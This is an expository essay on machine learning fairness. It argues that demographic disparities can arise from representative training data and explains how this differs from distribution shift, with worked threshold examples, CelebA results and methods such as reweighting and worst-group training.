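# Demographic bias from representative training data, and how it differs from distribution shift

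## Representative data, distribution shift and demographic disparity

Machine learning systems derive a rule from past examples and apply it to new cases. A bank's system may learn from the records of earlier borrowers which applicants are likely to repay, and a hospital's may learn from old X-rays to recognize broken bones. All such systems make mistakes, and the mistakes can affect some groups more than others, such as women more than men or older patients more than younger ones. A measured difference between groups in errors or decisions is a *demographic disparity*. The term is neutral, but people who call a disparity *bias* also claim that it wrongs somebody or shows a defect in the system.

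A system can fail one group more than another even when its training data match the population. *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (2017) points to cases in which machine learning works less well for minority groups "even when the training data is pristine", often because the minority does not follow the same patterns as the majority. A common explanation for disparities, that the training data left some people out, does not cover these cases. It applies when, for example, a system performs poorly on X-rays of old people because few were used in training, and the remedy is to collect data that match the population. To explain how disparities arise even with matching data, we need to define more exactly what it means for data to match a population.

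### Training and use as two distributions

Statisticians describe a population as a probability distribution. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, compare it to a fixed table in which each row holds one combination of characteristics and a weight for how common that combination is. Picking a person at random means picking a row with probability proportional to its weight.

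Three characteristics matter for the present question. X stands for the inputs that the model sees, such as an applicant's income or the pixels of an image. Y is the true outcome, such as whether the applicant repays. A is the group to which the person belongs. The training examples come from one distribution over these three, P_train(X, Y, A), and the cases that the system meets in use come from another, P_use(X, Y, A). *Distribution shift* is a difference between the two:

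P_train(X, Y, A) ≠ P_use(X, Y, A)

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, give the same definition for X and Y alone. Including A brings the make-up of the population into view, since the joint distribution is a product of three parts:

P(X, Y, A) = P(A) × P(X | A) × P(Y | X, A)

If the joint distribution P(A, X, Y) has changed, at least one of its factors P(A), P(X | A) and P(Y | X, A) has changed. For a lender, P(A) changes when the share of young applicants grows. P(X | A) changes when a recession lowers the incomes of applicants within each age group. P(Y | X, A) changes when interest rates rise and people can no longer repay on an income that used to be enough.

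Distribution shift is common. Suresh and Guttag (2021) observe in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* that data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and that data from the Boston of thirty years ago will probably not represent Boston today. The statistician David Hand thought the assumption that training data match future cases was "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

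The definition of distribution shift doesn't mention errors, and a shift can be harmless. In *WILDS*, a collection of test datasets for distribution shift, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) looked at models that list the kinds of object in a driving scene and found no substantial loss of performance across changes in weather, time of day or location.

### Three meanings of "representative"

The word "representative" has lacked a settled meaning for more than a century, though representative data would seem to be the opposite of shifted data. When the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed representative sampling to his colleagues in 1895, he meant a sample that was an "approximate miniature" of the population. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces how other meanings developed alongside that one. Three of them matter for machine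 learning.

*Representative data* in Kiær's sense come from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet, with each group in its real proportion. If one person in ten belongs to a minority, so does one training example in ten. This is the sense that rules out distribution shift, but it requires more than matching group proportions. A dataset can have the right share of women and still be unrepresentative if all the women came from a single hospital, because P(A) matches and P(X | A) does not. Chasalow and Levy add that no sample can match its population on every variable at once, so someone has to choose which variables to match.

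*Balanced data* contain equal numbers from each group, regardless of each group's share of the population. Some researchers also call such data representative. Chasalow and Levy cite the phrase "user-representative sets", which Buolamwini and Raji coined for datasets that give every subgroup of users equal weight.

*Coverage* is a looser aim, requiring only that the data include every relevant kind of case, in any proportion. It is also the most popular aim. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) read 108 papers that introduced new datasets at a leading machine learning conference in 2021. About 61% of the papers appealed to coverage, and only 14% to the idea of a miniature.

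These meanings conflict. If a population is 90% majority and 10% minority, a balanced training set makes P_train(A) 50/50 while P_use(A) is 90/10, so the balanced set is itself a case of distribution shift. Researchers sometimes create a shift this way. In one experiment, *MetaShift* (2022) trained a model to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which certain combinations of animal and setting were rare. Those combinations made up half of the test set.

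Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared training on a miniature of the population with training on a sample chosen for coverage. They drew training samples of 31,306 people each from US Census Bureau records of 195,665 working Californians. The miniature matched the state's mix of age, sex and race, while the coverage sample favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics. They then trained a simple linear model on each sample to predict income. On Californians outside the training data, the miniature gave a lower mean squared error (0.7915, against 0.8321 for the coverage sample) but a larger disparity between White residents, who made up 62.2% of the data, and Native Americans, who made up 0.9%. The disparity, measured by how far predictions depended on group among people with the same true income, was 0.0017 for the miniature and 0.0010 for the coverage sample. Training on all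 156,532 available records, five times as many, gave a disparity of 0.0016, barely below the miniature's.

The disparities on that measure are small in absolute terms, and the experiment covers only one linear model and one task. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if matching the population improves average performance but not performance for every group. When the researchers applied the Californian models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, where there was a real distribution shift, the ranking reversed in 41 of the 50 places, with the coverage sample giving the lower average error.

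### A threshold that fits the majority

An invented example shows the mechanism in isolation. Suppose a model has to predict whether a person is ill from x, the level of some substance in the blood. There are two groups, and in both, x is equally likely to take any value between −2 and 2. People in the majority group, who make up 90% of the population, are ill when x is above 0, while people in the minority group are ill only when x is above 1. The model is given x but not the group, so it can only choose one threshold t for everyone and predict illness when x is above t.

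The training data are unlimited and come from the very population in which the model will work. P_train and P_use are identical.

Most machine learning uses empirical risk minimisation, which selects the model with the lowest mean error over all training examples.

- Majority: people between 0 and t are ill, and the model says no. They occupy a stretch of length t out of 4, so the error rate is t/4.
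- Minority: people between t and 1 are healthy, and the model says yes. The error rate is (1 − t)/4.
- Everyone: 0.9 × t/4 + 0.1 × (1 − t)/4 = 0.025 + 0.2t.

The overall error grows with t in this range, so the best choice is t = 0. (Moving t below 0 or above 1 adds errors in both groups.) At t = 0, the model is wrong about nobody in the majority, about 25% of the minority, and about 2.5% of people overall. A developer who looked only at the overall error would think the model works well. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms in the minority, but for each false alarm avoided, the model would miss the illness of nine majority patients. At t = 1, the model is wrong about nobody in the minority and about 25% of the majority, and the overall error is 22.5%.

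Scarce data do not cause this result, since a billion more records would leave t at 0 in the threshold example. Scarcity does matter in a case that Suresh and Guttag describe, a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40 in which 5% are pregnant. They argue that even with perfect sampling, a model will probably be less reliable for pregnant people because it has fewer examples to learn from. More examples could fix that problem.

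Even the most complex model would make the same mistakes as this simple rule if it saw only x. Barocas and colleagues describe the standard result that the rule with the fewest errors answers yes wherever the chance of a yes, given the inputs, is above one half. When x is between 0 and 1, that chance is 90%, because nine in ten of the people in that range belong to the majority.

A model given the group label could avoid them by using a different threshold for each group. The example is limited in this respect, because real systems often have hundreds of inputs, and Barocas and colleagues show that many features, each only weakly related to group membership, can together predict it with high accuracy. A model with such inputs might apply the right threshold to each group without ever seeing a group label. The disparity arises when the groups need different rules and the inputs do not show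 which rule applies. The example proves that representative data can lead to a disparity, but not how often this happens.

*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) illustrates the same mechanism with college admissions. In its example, a college predicts students' performance from their scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Majority applicants hire tutors, take the test several times and report only their best score, while minority applicants do not. The same score therefore predicts different performance in the two groups. A model that isn't given group membership and can't fit both groups will fit the majority, because the majority contributes more to the average error.

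In the threshold example, balancing the data removes the advantage of favouring the majority but doesn't determine which threshold training selects. With equal numbers from each group, the average error on the training set is 12.5% at every threshold from 0 to 1, so average-error training might still select 0. A different aim would single out one threshold, for example worst-group training, which selects the model whose highest group error is lowest.

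### Two uses of the word "shift"

In the threshold example, the distribution stayed the same between training and use. Some researchers would still call it shift, because they also use the word for a difference between two groups within one population.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use "outcome shift" across subgroups to mean that the inputs have the same distribution in every group but the relation between inputs and outcome differs, as in the threshold example. They call a mismatch between the training data and the target population "selection", and assume there is none unless they state otherwise, so a careful reader can tell the two apart.

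Other work uses "distribution shift" for both problems. Koh and colleagues define it as a difference between training and test data. They then introduce "subpopulation shift", in which the test distributions are subpopulations of the training distribution and the aim is to do well on the worst of them. In effect, they test the model on each group as if that group were the whole population. By this standard the threshold model faces a shift, because it was trained on a mixture of 90% majority and 10% minority, and its worst test is on a population that is 100% minority. But the model still serves the same people, and only the scoring method has changed.

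*ProME* (2026), a paper on training models that perform well across groups, covers both ideas under the heading "Subpopulation Shift". One sentence describes group proportions that change after deployment. The next describes a model that does well on the training mixture but fails on a rare group with different internal patterns, which can happen without any change in the data distribution.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) has separate results for the effect of changed group proportions and for the gap between groups that average-error training can create. In the threshold model with t fixed at 0, the error rate is 0% for the majority and 25% for the minority, so the overall error is 25% of the minority's share of the population. If that share grows from 10% to 30% after training, the overall error triples,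 from 2.5% to 7.5%. This is a distribution shift, but the error rate within each group doesn't change. The disparity existed before the shift, and the shift raised the overall error only because of it. If both groups had the same error rate, changing their proportions would not have changed the overall error.

The statement "this disparity is due to shift" can therefore mean either that the groups differ from each other or that the training data differ from the cases in use. Only the first is true of the threshold example. Part of the dispute over bias and distribution shift comes from this ambiguity. If *distribution shift* means only a difference between training and use, shift and disparity can each occur with or without the other. The four cases below use an invented system for detecting fractures in X-ray images.

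| | No demographic disparity | Demographic disparity |
|---|---|---|
| **No distribution shift** | The hospital trains the system on a random sample of its own patients. The system misses 3% of fractures in younger patients and 3% in older ones. | The sample is just as good, but thinner bone makes fractures harder to see. The system misses 3% in younger patients and 12% in older ones. |
| **Distribution shift** | The hospital buys a new scanner with coarser images. The system now misses 9% in both age groups. | The new scanner blurs thin bone in particular. The system now misses 4% in younger patients and 20% in older ones. |

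Researchers disagree most about the upper right-hand cell, disparity without a shift. Some regard demographic bias as a kind of distribution shift, because a model trained on the whole population is applied to a different distribution in each group. Others hold that representative data can produce bias by themselves, because training to minimise average error favours the majority even when nothing changes between training and use. Still others argue that unequal error rates are not necessarily a flaw in the model, because the groups may differ in ways that make even the best possible predictions less accurate for one of them.

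## The view that demographic bias is a kind of distribution shift

Some demographic disparities begin with data from the wrong population, which makes it natural to treat bias as a kind of distribution shift. Arnold and Toner (2021) describe one such case in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They use a scheme from DeepMind's safety team to sort the accidental failures of AI systems into three kinds. In a *robustness* failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. In a *specification* failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. In an *assurance* failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

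Arnold and Toner classify distributional shift as a robustness problem. They first illustrate it with a fictional phone app that checks photographs of the skin for early signs of cancer. The app does very well in the developer's field tests, and millions of Americans use it to decide whether to see a doctor. A few years later, researchers notice thousands of additional late-stage diagnoses among Black patients, and hundreds of deaths. The developer trained and tested the app mainly on data from northern Europe, and it is much less accurate on dark skin.

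In this story, "bias" and "distribution shift" are two names for one problem. Dark skin is more common among the users than in the training data, and the app performs badly on it because it was trained on few examples. The field tests didn't reveal the problem because they also included too few people with dark skin. A safety engineer could have caught it without any theory of fairness, by asking whether the people in the tests resembled the people who would use the app. Much of the view's appeal is that developers can check for distribution shift by comparing two sets of data, and they already have many methods for dealing with it.

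The brief also lists past accidents, including wrongful arrests after false face recognition matches and a racially biased hospital algorithm, but doesn't assign them to the three categories. The hospital algorithm, which predicted patients' costs instead of how ill they were, looks more like a failure of specification than of robustness.

### Group shares and group errors

Liu and colleagues replace the analogy with definitions. They call one type of shift *group selection bias*. It occurs when the training data and the cases in use contain the same groups in different proportions:

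P_train(X ∈ U_g) ≠ P_use(X ∈ U_g) for at least one group g

P_train(Y | X) = P_use(Y | X)

U_g is the set of inputs that belong to group g, such as all photographs of dark skin. The first line means that some group is more or less common in use than in training. The second line means that the same input has the same meaning in training and in use. For example, a mole of a certain appearance is as likely to be cancerous in Chicago as in Stockholm.

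On the fairness side, they define *risk parity*. A model f satisfies it if its average loss is the same in every group:

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | A = a] = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | A = b] for all groups a and b

The loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. If it is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, risk parity means equal error rates.

The two definitions meet in the quantity that average-error training minimises. Write R_g(f) for the average loss in group g. The average over all training examples is then

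R(f) = Σ_g P_train(A = g) × R_g(f)

so each group's errors count in proportion to its share of the training data. If 95 of every 100 training photographs show light skin, a gain of one percentage point on light skin is worth as much as a gain of 19 points on dark skin. Liu and colleagues conclude that average-error training tends to favour majority groups and so fails to achieve risk parity. When the neglected groups are more common in use than in training, the overall error rises as well.

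The second line of their first definition requires P(Y | X) to stay fixed, which narrows the claim considerably. When the input reveals each person's group, a flexible model with plenty of data can avoid favouring the majority, so the claim holds only if the model is too simple or there are too few minority examples. If the same input goes with different probabilities of Y in different groups, P(Y | X) changes whenever the group shares do, which violates the definition. In the threshold example, the chance of illness at a blood level between 0 and 1 would fall from 90% to 50% if the minority grew from a tenth of the population to half.

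*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) gives a definition that covers this case, in which P(A) changes while P(X, Y | A) stays the same. Each group keeps its own pattern, and only the mixture of groups changes.

### Methods that serve both purposes

If unequal weights cause the disparity, the obvious remedy is to change the weights. *Reweighting* by group size takes three steps. The developer counts the examples n_g in each group, gives every example in the group the weight 1/n_g, and trains the model to minimise the weighted sum of losses:

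Σ_g (1/n_g) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), where i runs over the examples in group g

Weighting the training examples can make a group of 50 photographs count as much as a group of 950. Sampling each group equally often has a similar effect, as does discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. However, heavy weights on a few examples make the result depend on which examples happened to be in the sample. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* describes a compromise in which the weights move part of the way back towards the training proportions.

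Reweighting prepares a model for one particular mixture, with equal shares. Worst-group training prepares it for every mixture. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, start from a developer who doesn't know what the future group shares will be and wants the lowest error in the worst case. The error on any mixture is a weighted average of the group errors, and an average can't exceed its largest member. The worst possible mixture therefore consists entirely of the group with the highest error, and the developer's problem becomes

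min_f max_g R_g(f)

To solve it, their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes a training example and raises the weight of that example's group, with a larger increase when the model's loss on the example is higher. It rescales the weights to sum to one, then adjusts the model in proportion to the group's weight. Groups on which the model does badly therefore gain influence over training until the model improves on them.

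Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, point out that when the groups are demographic, this objective is identical to *minimax fairness*, which aims to make the model perform as well as possible for the worst-off group. This is the best formal argument for the view, because a researcher who worries about an unknown future population and one who worries about the worst-treated group will use the same formula and train the same model.

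Sagawa and colleagues tried worst-group training on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using a model trained to classify whether the person pictured was blond. They divided the 162,770 training images into four groups by gender and hair colour. Only 1,387 images showed blond men. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men were blond, so a model could score well by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair.

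| Training method in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on CelebA | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average-error training, standard settings | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group training, standard settings | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Average-error training, tuned settings | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Equal sampling from each group, tuned settings | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Worst-group training, tuned settings | 92.9% | 88.9% |

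With standard settings, worst-group training did not help. The network was large enough to memorise the training images, so its training accuracy was at least 99.9% even on the worst group, which left almost no error to reduce. The two methods gave different results only when the researchers prevented memorisation, either by penalising large values in the network or by stopping training early. Worst-group accuracy then rose to nearly 89%, while average accuracy fell by two points. Equal sampling did almost as well here but failed on a language task where the model had to judge whether one sentence contradicted or followed from another. On that task, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for average-error training and 77.7% for worst-group training.

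Later researchers found simpler ways to get much of the same gain on CelebA. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues discarded images until all four groups were the size of the smallest. This left 5,548 images, about 3% of the training set, but worst-group accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 86.9% for worst-group training in their own runs. Average-error training reached 79.7% when they chose its settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. Without group labels in the validation set, every method they tried lost between 10 and 24 points on average across four datasets. A good part of the improvement therefore came from selecting models by worst-group accuracy.

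Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained only the last layer of an ordinary network on a small balanced dataset. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The network had evidently learned to recognise blond hair on men, but its last layer had put too much weight on gender. However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it could help the worst group but that the model remained susceptible to misleading correlations.

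Fairness researchers use the same photographs. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) uses a method related to worst-group training on the CelebA hair-colour task, with gender as the protected group, and reduces its measure of disparity from 14.24 to 2.57.

The results are less encouraging in the broadest comparison, in which Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. They concentrated on the hard case in which developers have no group labels. The methods helped when a misleading correlation tied the group to the outcome, as in CelebA, or when one outcome was rare. They helped little when some groups had fewer examples, and not at all when a group was missing from the training data. Those last two conditions are the closest to the skin cancer app. On one large set of chest X-rays in which the main problem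 was unequal group sizes, worst-group accuracy was 68.6% with average-error training and 67.4% with worst-group training. Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that more of their positive predictions were wrong in the case where they did worst.

The need for group labels is also a practical obstacle. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that worst-group training requires a group label for every training and validation example.

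### Groups as environments

Liu and colleagues draw a second connection, which does not depend on group shares. It starts from a standard problem in research on distribution shift. If nearly all the waterbirds in a set of photographs have water behind them, a model may learn to recognise the water, and it will fail on a duck in a field. *Invariant learning* tries to prevent this by comparing several environments, such as photographs from different places, and searching for features Φ(X) whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them:

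P(Y | Φ(X), E = e) is the same for every environment e

The shape of the bird passes this test and the background does not.

Now let the environments be demographic groups. The condition becomes a requirement that the features have the same relation to the outcome in every group, and it closely resembles a criterion that fairness researchers call *test fairness*. A score S is test-fair if

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) for every score s

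Scores are test-fair when people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Liu and colleagues show that, under a further condition on the features, a model built on invariant features gives test-fair scores. Methods for recognising ducks in fields could therefore help a lender whose scores overstate one group's risk. Pfohl and colleagues also borrow from shift research, using its diagrams to compare groups within one population.

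The transfer works only if suitable features exist, and in the threshold example they don't. Blood levels have the same distribution in both groups, so any score based only on blood level does too. If each score also meant the same chance of illness in both groups, the groups would have equal rates of illness. But half of the majority is ill, compared with a quarter of the minority, so no method can produce a test-fair score from blood level alone.

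Invariant learning across groups compares groups within the training data, so it also involves no difference between training and use. The comparison makes just as much sense if the training data represent the population perfectly. Liu and colleagues have usefully shown that a method for one problem can be applied to another, but this doesn't make a difference between groups a distribution shift.

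### When training and use match

Group selection bias requires group shares to differ between training and use, so representative data rule it out by definition. The disparity can remain, however, because the formula for average-error training weights each group by its share of the training data, which gives larger groups more weight even when the data are representative.

The CelebA results fit this explanation. Sagawa and colleagues tested a model on images from the same distribution as its training images. It classified about 95% of the test images correctly but misclassified more than half of the blond men. This gap appeared when the researchers scored each group separately, with no change in distribution between training and testing.

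In the threshold example, average-error training selects t = 0, while worst-group training selects t = 0.5. At t = 0.5, the majority's error rate is 0.5/4 and the minority's is (1 − 0.5)/4, so both are 12.5%. This removes the disparity but raises the overall error from 2.5% to 12.5%. Among 2,000 people, 200 of them in the minority, the first threshold gives 50 false alarms, all in the minority. The second gives 25 false alarms in the minority and 225 missed illnesses in the majority. If the population is stable, the developer has accepted 200 extra mistakes to guard against a shift that will not happen.

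Defenders of the view can reply that a worst case is a legitimate standard even if it never occurs. A minority patient who takes the test at t = 0 and knows nothing about herself except her group faces a 25% chance of a wrong result. The test's accuracy for other people doesn't help her, so the all-minority population is the relevant one for her. Group shares that are stable nationally can also vary a great deal between clinics. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) builds this concern into its definition of fairness as stability when group shares change. Under that definition, a developer doesn't need to forecast the group shares in use. In the threshold example, t = 0.5 is the only threshold at which the overall error stays the same whatever the group shares are.

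This argument is a good defence of worst-group training but a weaker defence of the claim that bias is distribution shift, because it rests on what the minority patient is owed and would be just as strong if everyone knew that the population would never change. People who accept every fact in the example can still disagree about whether 25 fewer false alarms are worth 225 missed illnesses. CelebA shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale. In 1,000 photographs with the training mixture, about nine show blond men. With tuned settings, worst-group training classifies three or four more of these correctly but misclassifies about 24 more of the others.

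The worst case also depends on which groups someone chooses. If Sagawa and colleagues had divided the images by gender alone, the problem would have been nearly invisible, because a model that called every man dark-haired would classify 98% of the men in the training set correctly. Before the optimisation begins, someone has to decide that misclassifying blond men matters, because observed changes in population do not supply the list of groups.

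### Recorded and intended distributions

A broader version of the view also covers cases where the training and deployment data match, because it compares the recorded data with data as they should have been. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, claim that this approach can convert "any fairness problem into a distribution shift problem". An expert draws a diagram of how the data came about and marks as fair or unfair each path by which group membership affects the data. The target is a dataset, possibly hypothetical, without the unfair paths. The fairest model is the one that would perform best on that dataset.

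Data can match the population exactly and still be far from the intended distribution. One reason is the use of a proxy label. If a hospital uses its spending on patients to measure how ill they are, the recorded relation between X and Y differs from the intended one. Another reason is past injustice, as when discrimination in hiring has lowered the incomes that a lender now uses to predict repayment. Jones and Glocker give three examples from medical imaging. Patients in one place may get an ultrasound at a later stage of disease than patients in another because referral policies are inconsistent. Unequal access to healthcare may make a disease more common in one racial group. And when a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, the labels may be less accurate for reports in some languages.

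The broader version covers many more cases, but not all of them. In the threshold example, the records are correct, and the groups differ only in what a blood level means. An expert who regards that difference as ordinary biology has no unfair path to remove. The intended distribution is then the same as the recorded one, so the best model for it has its threshold at 0, and the minority's 25% error rate doesn't count as a problem.

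The broader version also risks being impossible to disprove. If the person who alleges a bias can also choose the ideal distribution, no observation could show that the bias was something other than a shift. Jones and Glocker acknowledge a form of this difficulty, which they call the "no fair lunch" problem: opposing accounts of how a dataset arose can fit the same data equally well. Suppose that records show a disease in 10% of one group and 6% of another. The second group may be healthier, in which case a model should predict lower risk for its members. Or doctors may be missing four in ten of its cases, in which case the same model is biased. Neither the records nor a fairness metric computed from them can show which explanation is correct.

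Once someone has fixed the intended distribution, though, the approach makes testable predictions. Jones and Glocker tested one on eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient characteristic such as age, sex or race. They relabelled a random 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy, trained ten models on the corrupted labels and ten on the original ones, and tested them all against the original labels. The loss of accuracy depended on how easily a network could distinguish the groups using the images. This ranged from an AUC of 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy when the AUC was below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy fell in the mislabelled group, and it fell further the easier the groups were to distinguish.

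This is probably because a network that can't tell the groups apart has to learn one rule for everybody, and the correct labels outnumber the false ones. A network that can tell the groups apart learns the false pattern for the group that has it. In the threshold example, telling the groups apart would have helped, because a model that could recognise the minority would have stopped making mistakes about it. So two disparities that the broader version describes in the same way can need opposite treatments.

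Some methods strip information about group membership from what a network learns. Jones and Glocker also prove that if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, such a method can't remove group information that ordinary training would have used without losing something that helps to predict the outcome. Removing the information makes sense only if it would mislead on the intended distribution. This would explain why several studies with matching test data found no consistent improvement from these methods over training that minimizes average error. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* cites a related theorem by Blum and Stangl, which shows that when a disadvantaged group has noisier labels or too few positive examples, requiring equal true positive rates across groups can recover the best rule for the uncorrupted data.

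These results depend on knowing the intended distribution, or at least how the recorded one departs from it. Jones and Glocker knew the right labels because they had introduced the errors themselves. A hospital can estimate the right labels by retesting a sample of its patients with a better test. A lender cannot sample the incomes people would have had without past discrimination, so it has to decide what the intended distribution is before it can measure how far the recorded one departs from it.

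## The view that representative data can themselves produce bias

Even if the training data match the population exactly, developers can disadvantage a group through their decisions about how to record outcomes, which inputs to use, what quantity to minimise or how far to shrink the finished model. Suresh and Guttag list seven sources of harm that can arise between collecting the data and using the system.

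| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe leads to a harmful model. | Word representations learned from news articles link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. |
| Representation bias | The sample contains too little of some part of the population. | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, come from the United States and 1% from China. |
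| Measurement bias | The recorded inputs or labels are poor stand-ins for what matters. | Arrests stand in for crimes, although police watch some communities more closely. |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different ones. | A tool trained on all of Twitter classifies lines from a local rapper as aggression. |
| Learning bias | A choice made in training widens a disparity. | Compressing a model costs rare groups the most accuracy. |
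| Evaluation bias | The test data do not represent the users. | A group is so rare in a standard test set that failures on it barely change the score. |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for a task that it does not suit. | Courts use a forecast of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence. |

Suresh and Guttag use "bias" to mean the cause of a harm, not a measured disparity. Representation bias is their closest category to distribution shift, since it often means that the training sample differs from the users. Most of the other categories can occur even when the sample matches the users. Historical bias, by definition, can arise "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled".

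Whether accurate data can count as biased depends on the standard of comparison. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. Data that match today's patients have no bias by the statistical standard. But if those patients receive unequal care, a system trained on the data to allocate healthcare may perpetuate the inequality, which is a bias by a moral standard. Danks and London suggest that developers might then deliberately train on data that differ from the population. They also describe bias that comes from using a system outside its intended setting, such as using a self-driving car in Britain after training it on American roads. This is a distribution shift, and they distinguish it from bias that arises in processing the data.

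*Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (Hooker, 2021) puts more weight on the design of the model. It argues against the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset and adds none of its own. Six mechanisms are relevant to that belief, and they differ in how much they depend on the data and in whether collecting more data of the same kind would help.

### One rule for groups with different patterns

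The threshold example showed that when one rule has to serve everyone, training to minimize average error sacrifices accuracy for the minority. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias, and add that the shared model may suit no group. If two equally large groups need thresholds of 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.5 is wrong for both.

Their example is a project on the tweets of gang-involved young people in Chicago. The researchers hired people from the community to interpret the tweets, and found that certain emojis and hashtags had local meanings that a general model would miss. Even if the mixture of tweets were the same in training and in use, the general model would still misread the local ones. A larger sample of Twitter would not help much if the model could not tell where a tweet came from.

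Training a separate model for each group would let the rule vary between groups. But when Chen, Johansson and Sontag tried this in preliminary tests for *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), error rates rose in every group, because each model had fewer examples and could not learn from the other groups.

### Too few examples of a small group

The pregnant patients in Suresh and Guttag's example face a different problem, a shortage of records. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records, 500 of them from pregnant patients, and wants to know how often a drug causes a side effect. The true rate is 20% among pregnant patients and among everyone else. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, is

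√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true rate and n the number of records. It comes to 0.4 percentage points for the 9,500 other patients and 1.8 points for the 500 pregnant ones. The hospital has sampled perfectly, and the drug works in the same way for everybody. Chance alone makes the estimate for pregnant patients less reliable.

More representative data would solve this problem, but the hospital would need 190,000 representative records to bring the standard error for pregnant patients down to 0.4 points. It could get the same precision by adding 9,000 records from pregnant patients alone, but this would make the dataset balanced and therefore no longer representative.

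### Inputs that carry less information about one group

Even with unlimited records, a model can only use the information in its inputs. Suppose half the people in each of two groups will fall ill. A blood test divides the first group into people with a 95% chance of illness and people with a 5% chance. It divides the second group into people with a 70% chance and people with a 30% chance. The most accurate possible rule predicts illness for everyone whose chance is above 50%, and it misclassifies 5% of the first group and 30% of the second.

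This can happen without any change between training and use. Another million blood tests would only confirm the figure of 30%, so the hospital needs a different test. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical analysis of algorithmic bias, gives a real example of such an input. Manufacturers calibrated blood oxygen monitors for light skin, and the monitors often fail to detect clinically important oxygen levels in people with dark skin. A model that uses these readings has the same problem. *The Challenges of Machine Learning and Their Economic Implications* makes a similar point about cameras, which engineers long optimised for light skin.

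### Statistical bias, variance and noise

A developer who finds that a model makes more errors in one group usually can't tell which of these three mechanisms is responsible. Chen and colleagues offer a way to separate them. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same population and training a model on each. For every group, the expected error then has three parts:

- *Noise* (N) is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available inputs.
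- *Statistical bias* (B) is the error that arises because the typical prediction, taken across all the training sets, differs from the best possible one.
- *Variance* (V) is the error that arises because predictions move around from one training set to the next.

The word "bias" has its statistical meaning here and implies no wrong to anybody. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is

Γ = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

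For yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms have weights that depend on how often the model agrees with the best rule. Squared error is the unweighted sum of its parts, so it makes an invented example easier to follow.

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. Stays in the larger group vary around their predictable average with a standard deviation of 2 days, which gives noise of 2² = 4. In the smaller group, the standard deviation is 3 days and the noise is 9. The model is too simple to fit the smaller group, and its typical prediction is 2 days too long for every member, which adds 2² = 4 to that group's expected squared error. The variance of the model's predictions across training samples is 0.3 for the larger group and 3 for the smaller one, which has a tenth as many examples.

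| Part of the squared error | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap | Gap with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Statistical bias | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.3 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| Total | 4.3 | 16 | 11.7 | 9.27 |

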